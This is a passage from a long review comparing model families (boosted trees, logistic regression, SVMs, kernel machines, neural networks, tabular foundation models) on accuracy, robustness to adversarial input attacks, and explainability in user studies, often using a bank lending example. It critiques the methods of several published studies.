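| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
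| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 84.6% | 86.2% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The explainable boosting machine matches CatBoost on two collections and is 0.9 and 2.0 points behind on the other two, which broadly supports Kruschel and colleagues. Logistic regression is 4.4 to 8.5 points behind CatBoost. Whether a model is interpretable is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy, since the gap between the explainable boosting machine and logistic regression is larger than the gap between the explainable boosting machine and a neural network.

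This large deficit seems to contradict Billa and colleagues, who could not distinguish logistic regression's performance from that of most of its rivals. However, their datasets all had two classes, and logistic regression may struggle more when there are several. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) offers some support for this explanation. It reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

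| Dataset | Classes | Logistic regression | Single tree | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | two | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Income | two | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Spam | two | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Customer churn | two | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Forest cover | several | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | several | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
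| Car ratings | several | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

On credit risk, logistic regression matches the neural network and beats the tree. It is slightly behind the network on income and spam, and far behind on the three datasets with several classes. The single tree comes within 0.03 of the network on five of the seven datasets but does much worse on hand gestures. These trees could be up to 20 questions deep, so some may be too large to read.

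Logistic regression may have done worse partly because of how it was set up. Elhadri and colleagues tuned only its maximum number of training steps. They also converted ordered categories into single numbers, which forces a linear model to give every step up the scale the same effect. Giving each category its own weight might produce a much better result on the car ratings.

Changing the metric can also create or hide a gap. If 20% of a bank's customers leave, a model that predicts everyone will stay is 80% accurate but has a macro F1 of only 0.44, because it finds none of the leavers. On the churn data, Elhadri and colleagues' own model has a macro F1 of 0.752 and an accuracy of 0.861. They report the accuracies in a separate table, mostly beside figures copied from papers with different test set-ups, so comparing numbers across the two tables would be misleading.

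### SVMs and newer kernel machines

SVMs have almost disappeared from these comparisons. The studies by Billa and colleagues, Eisenberg and colleagues, and Elhadri and colleagues leave them out, as do OmniTabBench and the tables in the TabPFN-3.5 report. One likely reason is training time, which for an SVM with an RBF kernel grows at least as fast as the square of the number of cases, so training on ten times as many borrowers takes at least a hundred times as long.

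The best large-scale evidence on SVMs is about a decade old. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, found no significant difference between random forests, boosted trees and RBF-kernel SVMs. Rating the SVM's accuracy as "high" was reasonable against the models of that time, but that rating does not establish where SVMs would rank on the TabArena leaderboard, because boosted trees and neural networks have improved since.

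Beaglehole, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) introduced xRFM, a newer kernel machine that learns from the data which features should count most when it compares two cases. It also uses a tree to divide large datasets into manageable parts. In the developers' own tests against 31 other methods, xRFM had the best results on 100 regression datasets, and on 200 classification datasets it beat boosted trees and was competitive with the best methods. The rivals included the second version of TabPFN but none of the models at the top of the 2026 table. These results show that kernel machines can still compete, but an SVM with a fixed kernel doesn't learn its measure of similarity from the data as xRFM does.

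### Images and text

The gaps are much larger for images. A column in a loan table has a meaning on its own, such as income, but a pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours. Neural networks learn useful combinations of pixels, which people had to design by hand for earlier methods. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top prediction was wrong for 37.5% of the test images, compared with 45.7% for the best previously published method, which used linear classifiers on hand-designed features. By 2022, a network called CoCa had an error rate of 9.0% on a similar test from the same collection.

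In modern benchmarks that mix tables with images, all the methods compared now use neural networks in some form. MulTaBench, one of the benchmarks in the Prior Labs report, has 20 datasets with an image column and 20 with free text. Models that can't take images or text as input are given a numerical summary produced by a pretrained neural network. A hospital that applied boosted trees to such summaries of X-rays would have an opaque system even if every tree were short, because the trees' inputs would come from a neural network.

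Results on text fall between those on tables and images. In Atrey and colleagues' study, BERT beat logistic regression by 2 to 6 points on Amazon reviews with the same word encoding. On STRABLE, a benchmark of 108 datasets, a simple encoding based on word frequencies did best for short text inside tables, such as addresses and job titles. The choice of model still mattered on STRABLE, where the strongest version of TabPFN-3.5 beat boosted trees on 98% of the data splits.

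### Readable foundation models

Some researchers are trying to make foundation models' predictions easier to inspect without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last stage of the foundation model TabICL with a kernel. The resulting model, KernelICL, predicts with a weighted average of the training labels, so a lender can list the past borrowers who influenced a decision and the exact weight of each.

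The best version of KernelICL was 82.88% accurate on average over 55 datasets, compared with 83.05% for a single TabICL model and 83.33% for TabICL's usual ensemble. The differences were not statistically significant. But this version of KernelICL spreads the weight for each prediction over many cases. With 1,000 past borrowers, a typical prediction would depend on them roughly as if 290 counted equally, which is too many for a loan officer to review. When Miftachov and colleagues limited each prediction to the five most similar cases, a list short enough to read, accuracy fell to 81.28%, about 1.8 points below the single TabICL model.

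Most of the computation also happens before the weighted average, when the neural network determines which borrowers count as similar in a way that a person can't follow. This learned similarity is important for accuracy. At comparable sparsity, KernelICL was about 5 points more accurate than ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction, which measures similarity on the original features. On a diabetes dataset, the five neighbours it selected were especially close in glucose and body mass index, both established risk factors. This is reassuring about the results of the similarity measure, but doesn't explain how the network calculates similarity.

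Eisenberg and colleagues tested KernelICL themselves and found larger gaps, of 0.5 to 4.7 points behind TabICLv2, depending on the collection and the kernel. Part of the difference is because KernelICL builds on the original TabICL, and TabICLv2 is the improved version. Eisenberg and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, TICL³, which gives each applicant a linear formula with one weight per feature. TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 points behind TabICLv2 and 0.7 to 1.8 points ahead of the best tree ensemble in each collection.

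TICL³ produces formulas that look like logistic regression but change from one applicant to the next. The foundation model finds similar past borrowers, which TICL³ uses to adjust a formula shared by everyone. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was 76.1% accurate, and the adjusted formulas were 89.9%. A feature with a weight of zero can still affect the decision by changing which borrowers the foundation model selects. Two applicants with almost the same income and debt could also receive noticeably different formulas.

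Elhadri and colleagues' XNNTAB works on an ordinary neural network instead. It breaks the network's internal signals into simpler features and describes each with a short rule, such as "unmarried, aged 37 or under and with less than a certain level of education". On all seven datasets, its macro F1 was no more than 0.001 below the original network's. But the rules describe the features only partially. The one quoted here covers 61% of the training cases that strongly activate its feature. An average decision involves about three of these features on the spam data and 115 on the forest data.

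These models weaken the link between accuracy and opacity, because users can inspect the last step of a prediction with little loss of accuracy. A bank that wants to show an applicant comparable past cases could use KernelICL. A bank that has to publish a single lending rule in advance would still need something like a short tree, a points system or an additive model such as the explainable boosting machine, which is often close to boosted trees in accuracy on tabular data.

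## Attack experiments: how accuracy falls when inputs are manipulated

Accuracy benchmarks test models on inputs that nobody has tampered with, but loan applicants and intruders trying to get past a network monitor have a reason to tamper. Researchers can calculate exactly how much tampering it takes to change the decision of a linear model or a single tree. With kernel SVMs, large tree ensembles and neural networks, they usually have to attack the model and count how often they succeed.

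### How an attack experiment works

The researcher searches for a change to the input, within the perturbation budget, that makes the model err, then repeats the search at larger budgets. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives a falling curve. The curves of two models can cross, so the model that is more robust at a small budget can be less robust at a large one.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model and can calculate its gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each feature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every feature by the maximum allowed amount in one step, in the direction that increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of the change and moves the input towards the nearest part of the decision boundary.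 A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

Gradient attacks don't work on trees. The bank's tree gives the same answer for every debt below 0.6, so its gradient is zero in that range. Attacking a tree requires a different method, which makes it hard to compare trees with the other families under the same attack.

A search for input changes that fool a model can miss one that works, so these experiments can overstate a model's robustness but not understate it. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses white-box attacks, because an attacker with full knowledge of the model comes closest to the worst case. The benchmark covers five attacks, four models and eleven tabular datasets. It also scores how noticeable each change is, using measures such as its size and the number of features it alters, because an odd entry in a form is easier to spot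 than a slightly darker pixel in an image.

### Kernel machines against neural networks

In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues asked whether some model families are harder to attack than others. They compared neural networks with several kernel machines, including SVMs and kernel logistic regression, which computes its score like an SVM but is trained with logistic regression's measure of error. For each model type, they chose the settings with the best accuracy on unaltered validation data.

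The table shows some of their PGD results on two sets of small images. Each pixel has 256 levels of brightness, and a budget of 8 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 levels. The Laplacian kernel is a less smooth alternative to the RBF kernel. LeNet is a small image network and WideResNet is a much larger one. Both were trained without defences.

| Images and budget | Kernel logistic regression (Laplacian) | SVM (Laplacian) | SVM (RBF) | LeNet | WideResNet |
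|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 0 | 88.2% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| Clothing, 4 | 81.4% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 55.7% | 13.5% |
| Clothing, 8 | 73.0% | 69.1% | 50.7% | 26.9% | 0.0% |
| Clothing, 20 | 48.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Japanese characters, 0 | 92.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| Japanese characters, 4 | 89.3% | 87.3% | 88.7% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
| Japanese characters, 8 | 85.1% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 87.3% | 95.0% |
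| Japanese characters, 20 | 62.6% | 60.4% | 49.5% | 57.6% | 30.7% |

On clothing images, kernel machines are much more accurate than normally trained neural networks at every attack budget above zero. Yadav and colleagues report leads of up to 40 percentage points with all ten classes and up to 70 points with only two. They conclude that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks.

The results for Japanese characters are less clear. At budgets of 4 and 8, both networks beat all three kernel machines in the table, and the Laplacian models lead only at 20. Even at a budget of 40, it is unclear whether the RBF-kernel SVM beats LeNet, because Yadav and colleagues give two scores for the SVM, 16.2% and 3.9%, and LeNet scores 4.1%. A user who expects only small changes to these images would do better with WideResNet.

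Adversarial training narrows the gap. At a budget of 40 on the Japanese characters, it raised LeNet's robust accuracy from 4.1% to 28.0%. Kernel logistic regression with an RBF kernel reached 73.4% without adversarial training, although it was less accurate than almost every other model on unaltered images. Kernel machines can also be trained adversarially, but the process is slow. Training kernel logistic regression on all ten classes took about 30 seconds with standard training and about 24 hours with adversarial training.

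### Why earlier studies found SVMs fragile

Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 master's thesis in which Wang tested SVMs with linear and RBF kernels and found that they were not robust. The choice of kernel may explain much of the disagreement. On clothing at a budget of 8, replacing the RBF kernel with the Laplacian one raises the SVM's robust accuracy by 18 points while its ordinary accuracy barely changes. In 2017, Han and Rubinstein found that carefully making an RBF kernel less smooth made an SVM much harder to evade.

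Yadav and colleagues also found that smoother kernels were less robust on three of four image datasets, with no clear pattern on the fourth, which contained images of clothing. A shorter length scale, which makes similarity fall off faster with distance, generally made Laplacian kernels more robust but sometimes less accurate on unaltered images. Wang's SVMs could therefore have been fragile because of their kernels and settings, but Yadav and colleagues did not rerun the earlier experiments to check.

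Another possible explanation is gradient masking, in which a model's gradient is so small or misleading that an attack following it fails even though the decision boundary is close. The kernel machines would then only have looked robust. Near the example applicant, the bank's SVM score rises by about 1.4 per unit of income when γ = 1, but by only about 1.4 billionths when γ = 100. The boundary is 0.083 away in both cases, but with γ = 100 an attack that takes steps in proportion to the gradient would hardly move.

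To check for masking, Yadav and colleagues used a black-box attack called SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing outputs at random pairs of nearby points. If masking had protected a model from PGD, SPSA should have fooled it more often than PGD did. SPSA fooled SVMs and kernel logistic regression less often, which is evidence against masking.

One model, the Laplacian random feature classifier, failed the check. Random feature classifiers are fast approximations of kernel machines. On Japanese characters at an attack budget of 8, the Laplacian version kept 84.6% accuracy under PGD but only 30.1% under SPSA. Testing with PGD alone would have placed it among the most robust models in the study.

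Passing the check doesn't prove that a model is robust, because an attack designed for kernel machines might do better than either of these attacks. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tuned the main attacks for neural networks. They think this probably didn't distort the results, because kernel machines should have smooth surfaces that gradient attacks can follow.

### The same comparison on tables

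Yadav and colleagues also attacked three tabular datasets, using a method that keeps the altered rows consistent with rules found in the data. The kernel machines they tested were kernel ridge regression, which trains a kernel model with squared error, and the recursive feature machine, which also learns which features matter. They did not test trees or SVMs on these datasets.

| Dataset and budget | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
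|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites, unaltered | 94.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| Phishing websites, 0.01 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
| Phishing websites, 0.075 | 31.5% | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Bank marketing, unaltered | 87.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Bank marketing, 0.01 | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| Bank marketing, 0.075 | 64.6% | 85.9% | 70.8% |
| Adult (income), unaltered | 84.3% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| Adult (income), 0.01 | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |
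| Adult (income), 0.075 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 30.4% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on phishing and bank marketing and less robust on Adult, but the figures for the first two datasets are more mixed. Only the recursive feature machine beats the network at every budget on phishing, and only kernel ridge regression does so on bank marketing. On Adult, kernel ridge regression was already 12 points behind the network before the attack, but the recursive feature machine started within 4 points and finished 30 points behind. The researchers have no explanation yet.

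These scores are also not quite robust accuracies. Robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. But kernel ridge regression's score on phishing rises from 31.1% at a budget of 0.01 to 36.8% at 0.03. One likely reason is that each score covers only the altered rows that satisfied the rules, so the models and budgets were not all tested on the same cases.

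### Logistic regression, trees and boosted trees

The broadest attack experiment on simple tabular models comes from the software company Howso. In *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2026) compared the company's own method, which predicts from similar past cases, with five others on 27 datasets. The attack keeps each altered case plausible by confining it to a region defined by the most similar training cases. The weaker version uses one similar case and the stronger version uses three.

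| Model | Unaltered | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 83.5% | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 83.4% | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| Howso | 81.9% | 73.7% | 59.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 75.7% | 43.6% |
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 74.2% | 68.4% |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |

Logistic regression ranks fifth of six models on unaltered data and first under the stronger attack. A lender who expects manipulation could therefore prefer it to boosted trees that are 4 points more accurate on honest applications. The ranking reverses only partly, because the single tree, though simple and readable, is behind both boosted models before and after the attack.

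The same nearest-neighbours model falls from first place under the weaker attack to last under the stronger one. This may be because the attack, like the method, relies on similar training cases. The attack limits changes by the position of other cases rather than by a fixed distance, so these scores aren't comparable with robust accuracies reported for a stated maximum distance.

Hazard and colleagues have a commercial interest in Howso, but Howso came fourth under the stronger attack, and they had no obvious reason to favour logistic regression. Chance is a bigger concern because some test sets were tiny. One had only 12 cases, so a single decision moves accuracy by 8 points. Logistic regression still held up better on the median dataset, losing 6.7 points under the stronger attack, compared with 16.7 for the decision tree. The comparison includes no SVM or neural network.

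### Attacks that produce impossible cases

Some fields in a table allow only certain values, whereas an image attack can change any pixel. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* by attacking one model in several ways. The model, a CatBoost classifier, detects network intrusions from two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state. It was 99.3% accurate on the 1,000 cases they used.

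| Untargeted attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| ZOO, designed for images | 99.3% |
| Boundary Attack, corrected to give valid rows | 90.1% |
| HopSkipJump, corrected to give valid rows | 57.3% |
| HopSkipJump, as designed for images | 18.8% |
| A2PM, set up with the table's rules | 11.3% |

Without corrections, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into fields that can only hold 0 or 1. No real connection could look like that, so the 18.8% figure is not evidence about real intruders. The model is still vulnerable, because A2PM lowered accuracy even further using valid rows, and took only a fifth of a second.

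Silva and colleagues combine their measurements into a robustness score out of 100 that discounts unrealistic changes. In the worst case, the same CatBoost model scored 73 ("robust") under the uncorrected image attacks and 13 ("not robust") under attacks suited to tables. A company could therefore get the "robust" label by choosing attacks that don't fit its data.

Their test of realism is lenient because it accepts attacks that change both the protocol and the connection state, and it doesn't check whether the altered traffic would still work as an intrusion. A score of 13 may therefore understate how well a model would perform against real intruders.

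### Applicants who alter their loan forms

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) attacked only features an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, debt-to-income ratio and the stated purpose of the loan. Using about 396,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, they tested logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer, a type of neural network better known from language models.

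They used FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise, which randomly sets some values to their minimum or maximum. FGSM and PGD could change each feature by up to a tenth of its range. If the highest income in the data were $1 million, an applicant could overstate their income by about $100,000, which is more than the average borrower's income of about $74,000.

The table gives AUCs because accuracy can be misleading when most borrowers repay. PGD gave almost the same results as FGSM. For logistic regression they were identical, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so many small steps end at the same point as one large step.

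| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Neural network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| Unaltered | FGSM | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.868 |
| Unaltered | Noise | 0.861 | 0.855 | 0.864 |
| Part FGSM | Unaltered | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Part FGSM | FGSM | 0.947 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| Part FGSM | Noise | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.858 |
| Part noise | FGSM | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
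| Part noise | Noise | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.879 |

With ordinary training, the three models perform equally well before the attacks and lose similar amounts under them, between 0.028 and 0.046. Logistic regression loses slightly more than the others under FGSM, and the share of eventual defaulters it identifies falls from 76% to 65%.

Training on one kind of attack did little to protect models against another. Models trained with FGSM examples did slightly worse on noisy data than models with no defence. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of attacks, which gave the two neural models the most balanced results.

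#### Why the attacked test looks easier

The results for models trained and tested on FGSM attacks are strange, because manipulation should make defaulters harder to identify. Logistic regression trained this way has an AUC of 0.947 on attacked applications, well above the 0.904 that the undefended model has on honest ones.

The most likely explanation is that the attack revealed which loans had defaulted. Niewzwaag and colleagues describe versions of the attack that push defaulted loans towards the "fully paid" class, and their results suggest that they altered only those loans. The undefended logistic regression correctly classifies 83.9% of repaid loans as "fully paid" on the unaltered test, and the figure is the same on the FGSM, PGD and DeepFool tests. If the attack had also pushed repaid loans towards "fully paid", the model would have correctly classified some that it had wrongly flagged,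 and the figure would have risen. The network and the transformer show the same pattern.

If an attack alters only defaulters' data, the alteration itself becomes a sign of default. For example, a feature that follows the same normal distribution for defaulters and non-defaulters, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has no predictive value, so its AUC is 0.5. If the attack adds 0.1 to this feature for defaulters only, a model that treats high values as a warning sign has an AUC of 0.76. If the attack adds 0.1 for everyone, the AUC is still 0.5. A real lender can't benefit from this effect, because nobody knows at the time of application who will default, and people who go on to repay also exaggerate their incomes.

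Niewzwaag and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the fixed-size change creates a shift the model learns to recognise, which makes altered defaults easier to separate. They don't discuss the fact that this shift depends on the true label.

The altered applications used to test the retrained logistic regression must also have been calculated against a different model, presumably the undefended one. An FGSM attack calculated from a linear model's own weights always moves a defaulter's score towards approval, so it can't increase the share of defaulters the model catches. Yet the retrained model caught 86.8% of defaulters with altered applications, compared with 71.0% of those with unaltered ones.

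The 0.947 figure therefore does not show that adversarial training protects a lender. The researchers repeated the study on loans from another platform, Prosper, and the results ranked in the same order, but the same pipeline would reproduce the same fault. A sound test would recalculate the attack for each retrained model and alter applications regardless of whether the applicant later defaults.

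The results for noise are more reliable because the noise altered repaid loans too. On noisy test data, training with noise raised the AUC by 0.018 for the neural network and 0.015 for the transformer, but only 0.002 for logistic regression. A linear model has fewer ways to adapt, which may explain the difference.

### Attacks that carry over from one family to another

Keeping a model secret gives limited protection. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) built adversarial examples from images of handwritten digits against one type of model and tested them on others. An SVM and a decision tree misclassified about nine in ten of the examples built against logistic regression, but a deep network misclassified only about 6%. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to build adversarial examples, and submit them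 to the real model.

The same approach works against newer models. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* that small changes to test cases could significantly lower the accuracy of TabPFN and TabICL. They also used these models to create adversarial examples that random forests and boosted trees misclassified. A bank that replaced its boosted trees with a foundation model to improve accuracy would still need to test the new model against manipulated inputs.

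CERTIFAI, a tool that Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh introduced in 2019, ranked neural networks as the most robust family and decision trees as the least, an order that Papernot and colleagues' results might also suggest. The tool searches for the nearest altered case that gets a different decision and averages the distances. An average distance can rank models differently from robust accuracy. Suppose one model's distances for four correctly classified applicants are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 2.0, and another's are all 0.2. The first model has the higher average, 0.54, but if an attacker can move each input by at most 0.1, it still classifies only one applicant correctly, while the second model classifies all four correctly.

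### Which differences belong to the family

Some differences follow from the type of model. An optimal attack on any linear model takes only one step. Attacks that follow a gradient don't work on decision trees, but attacks that search for the trees' split thresholds can. These differences determine which tests are valid for each type of model, but not how well a trained model will do on them.

Measured robustness varies about as much within model families as between them. On the clothing images at an attack budget of 8, LeNet and WideResNet differ by 27 points and the two SVMs by 18, while the weaker SVM and the stronger network differ by 24. Robust training can make a larger difference. In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments, it raised the robust accuracy of boosted trees on breast cancer data by 74 points, far more than any gap between families in the Howso comparison.

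Ordinary logistic regression tends to lose less accuracy under attack than ordinary decision trees on small tabular datasets. This is the best-supported claim about a whole model family, but it rests mainly on one study with one kind of attack. The evidence that kernel machines are more robust than ordinary neural networks is strongest for simple images and large attack budgets. It doesn't carry over to the Adult data and can't be assumed to hold for loan applications. A lender can learn more by attacking its own candidate models, changing only the features that applicants control and recalculating the attack after each round of training.

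## User studies: which models people find explainable

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy and robustness to attack without human subjects, but they need them to find out whether people understand the model. In the simplest user studies, researchers show people an explanation and ask how good they think it is. Other studies test understanding by having people predict the model's output, work out what would change it, or notice when it is wrong. A few test whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

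Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the others. A loan officer might like the bank's three-leaf tree and predict its outputs perfectly, but still lend to the wrong people because the tree misclassifies them.

### How medical students rated five models

The expert charts rank simple models as the most explainable and deep networks as the least. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues tested that ranking on medical students in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022). The researchers trained five types of model to detect heart disease from a table of 303 patients and brain tumours from 3,762 scans. After removing careless responses, they had 100 students for the heart models and 101 for the scan models.

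The students imagined being a physician who could not delegate the case. They looked at a picture of how each model reached a prediction and rated the explanation from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), without knowing how accurate the models were.

| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Scans: accuracy | Scans: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
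| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| SVM (RBF kernel) | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The explainability ratings form three groups, with trees and random forests at the top, linear regression and the SVM in the middle, and the neural network at the bottom. Herm and colleagues conclude that explainability does not fall smoothly as accuracy rises. In the charts, linear models had ranked above trees for explainability, and ensembles such as random forests just above deep networks.

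The ratings depend heavily on what the students saw. They rated the network 2 after seeing its answer with no explanation. They did not see all of the forest's 100 trees, and Herm and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated its rating. Herm and colleagues attribute the tie between linear regression and the SVM to both having a weight for each feature. That can't be right, because this SVM has an RBF kernel and so has no such weights. The students may have been judging styles of diagram more than types of model, and Herm and colleagues stress how much the design of an explanation matters.

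#### Problems with the accuracy figures

The linear model in this study is linear regression, which predicts a number, not logistic regression. It classified 44.5% of the scans correctly, which is worse than always answering "no tumour". That answer would be right 55.3% of the time, because 2,079 of the 3,762 scans show no tumour. One possible cause is overfitting, since each scan has 50,176 pixels and a model with one weight per pixel would have 13 times as many weights as there were scans. The decision tree classified 58.0% correctly, only 2.7 percentage points better than always answering "no tumour".

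The heart results are less odd but imprecise. Herm and colleagues split the 303 patients into 15 parts for cross-validation, so each test used about 20 patients, and one patient could change its accuracy by 5 points. Only linear regression differed significantly from the other models. The network's 2-point lead over the SVM could easily be chance, and its 10-point lead over the tree was not statistically significant either. Its 23-point lead on the scans is much more reliable and fits the wider evidence that neural networks do best on images.

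The same group had run a similar study with four datasets in 2021, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, with Wanner as lead author. It covered low-stakes and high-stakes uses, and both classification and the prediction of numbers. It also found that the trade-off was less gradual than the charts suggest and varied with the situation. Herm and colleagues report that their averaged results match those of the earlier study. This makes a fluke less likely, but because the team reused its own design, it may also have repeated any flaws in it.

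### Whether people understand what they rate highly

*I Don't Get It, But It Seems Valid!* (Herm, Wanner, Seubert and Janiesch, 2021), another experiment by this group, tested understanding as well as opinion. Herm reprinted it in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* (2023). The 165 participants saw predictions of wine quality, bakery sales or the remaining life of a jet engine. They rated six presentations: the five types of model, plus the neural network with a SHAP explanation. Each participant then chose a favourite and answered six questions about it, such as whether acidity had a large influence on the wine's quality.

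These are the results for wine, which 55 people saw:

| Presentation | Median rating | People who chose it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with SHAP | 6 | 14 | 81% |
| Decision tree | 5 | 12 | 79% |
| Linear regression | 5 | 6 | 67% |
| Random forest | 5 | 3 | 67% |
| SVM | 5 | 12 | 55% |
| Network alone | 4 | 8 | 34% |

The same network ranks first with SHAP and last without it. But people chose which model to answer questions about, so the groups may have differed in ability or interest. The questions also suited SHAP, which shows how much each feature matters. *Technical Realization*, a note on the experiment's models, states that the SVM had no such display because its kernel does not allow one. But SHAP works on any model, so the team could have applied it to the SVM. The gap between 81% and 55% is therefore partly due to some people having a feature chart and others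 not.

Herm reports that the network with SHAP also led in the other two scenarios, but those results are less reliable. Only two people answered questions about the SVM in the bakery scenario, and only two each about the tree and the plain network in the jet engine scenario. The published overall score for the bakery SVM is 38%, although its six question scores average 75%. Herm also reports a correlation of 0.91 between ratings and understanding, but it is based on only six averages, one per presentation, so it is weak evidence that people understand the explanations they like.

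### Working through a model by hand

In a stricter test, people are given the whole model and asked to run it themselves. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, did this with 1,000 people, using decision trees, logistic regression and small neural networks. Participants saw the trees as flow charts and the other models as worksheets, where they filled in the multiplications and additions step by step. They worked out the model's answer for one case, then its answer after a small change to the input.

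One reason to test this, according to Slack and colleagues, is that a defence lawyer may need to check that a client's risk score is correct and argue about how much it would change if one fact about the client were different.

The results supported the usual view that trees and logistic regression are easier to follow than networks. Participants made more mistakes as the number of steps increased, and the largest networks in the study were too difficult for them. Slack and colleagues limit the finding to the models, data and layouts they used. Every model was perfectly accurate on artificial data with two to five features, so real models could be much harder to follow.

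Slack and colleagues counted the operations needed to reach an answer, a measure that applies to both trees and linear models. Billa and colleagues had to count nodes for trees and nonzero weights for linear models. The operation count can also vary between cases in a single model. In one of Slack and colleagues' trees, a case that reached an answer after 5 questions took 17 operations, and a case that needed 10 questions took 32. By the same count, the bank's tree takes 5 operations to refuse someone for high debt and 8 to approve anyone. Slack and colleagues did not include SVMs, but one with an RBF kernel and hundreds of support vectors would presumably do badly.

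### Trees or weights

People can follow both decision trees and linear models, and which is better for a lender's staff depends partly on the pattern in the data. If a bank should approve everyone whose income exceeds their debt, with both measured from 0 to 1, a linear model needs only two weights, 1 and −1. A tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. If it cuts income into 25 equal strips and sets one debt threshold in each, it has 50 leaves and still gets 1% of evenly spread applicants wrong. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses this kind of boundary as an example and argues that such a tree is no more informative to a person than a network's weights.

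*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) found the same dependence in an experiment with 340 people. The researchers trained one neural network to grade wine and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, each using six features. Participants saw a simplified copy of the network as a linear model, a decision tree or both. In one task they predicted the network's answer, and in another they changed one feature to reverse it.

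Weights helped most on the wine task, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most on the mushroom task, where the pattern was less linear. People's predictions were significantly less accurate when they had to recall the tree's rules than when they could see them, but there was no significant difference for weights. A loan officer may therefore do better with a tree they can look at than with one they learned in a training course. A refused customer needs to work out how to reverse a decision, which people found harder than predicting one with either format.

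Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. In Rawshan and colleagues' review, one study found that rules helped people predict a model's behavior with less effort, another found that LIME's weights worked better than rules, and a large one found that trees were easier to follow than logistic regression. The reviewers conclude that neither format is always better.

Layout also matters when the rules are similar. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve using decision tables, trees or written rules. People answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid, than with the other two formats. A bank can convert a small tree into a table without changing any decisions, so a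 model's explainability depends partly on how it is presented.

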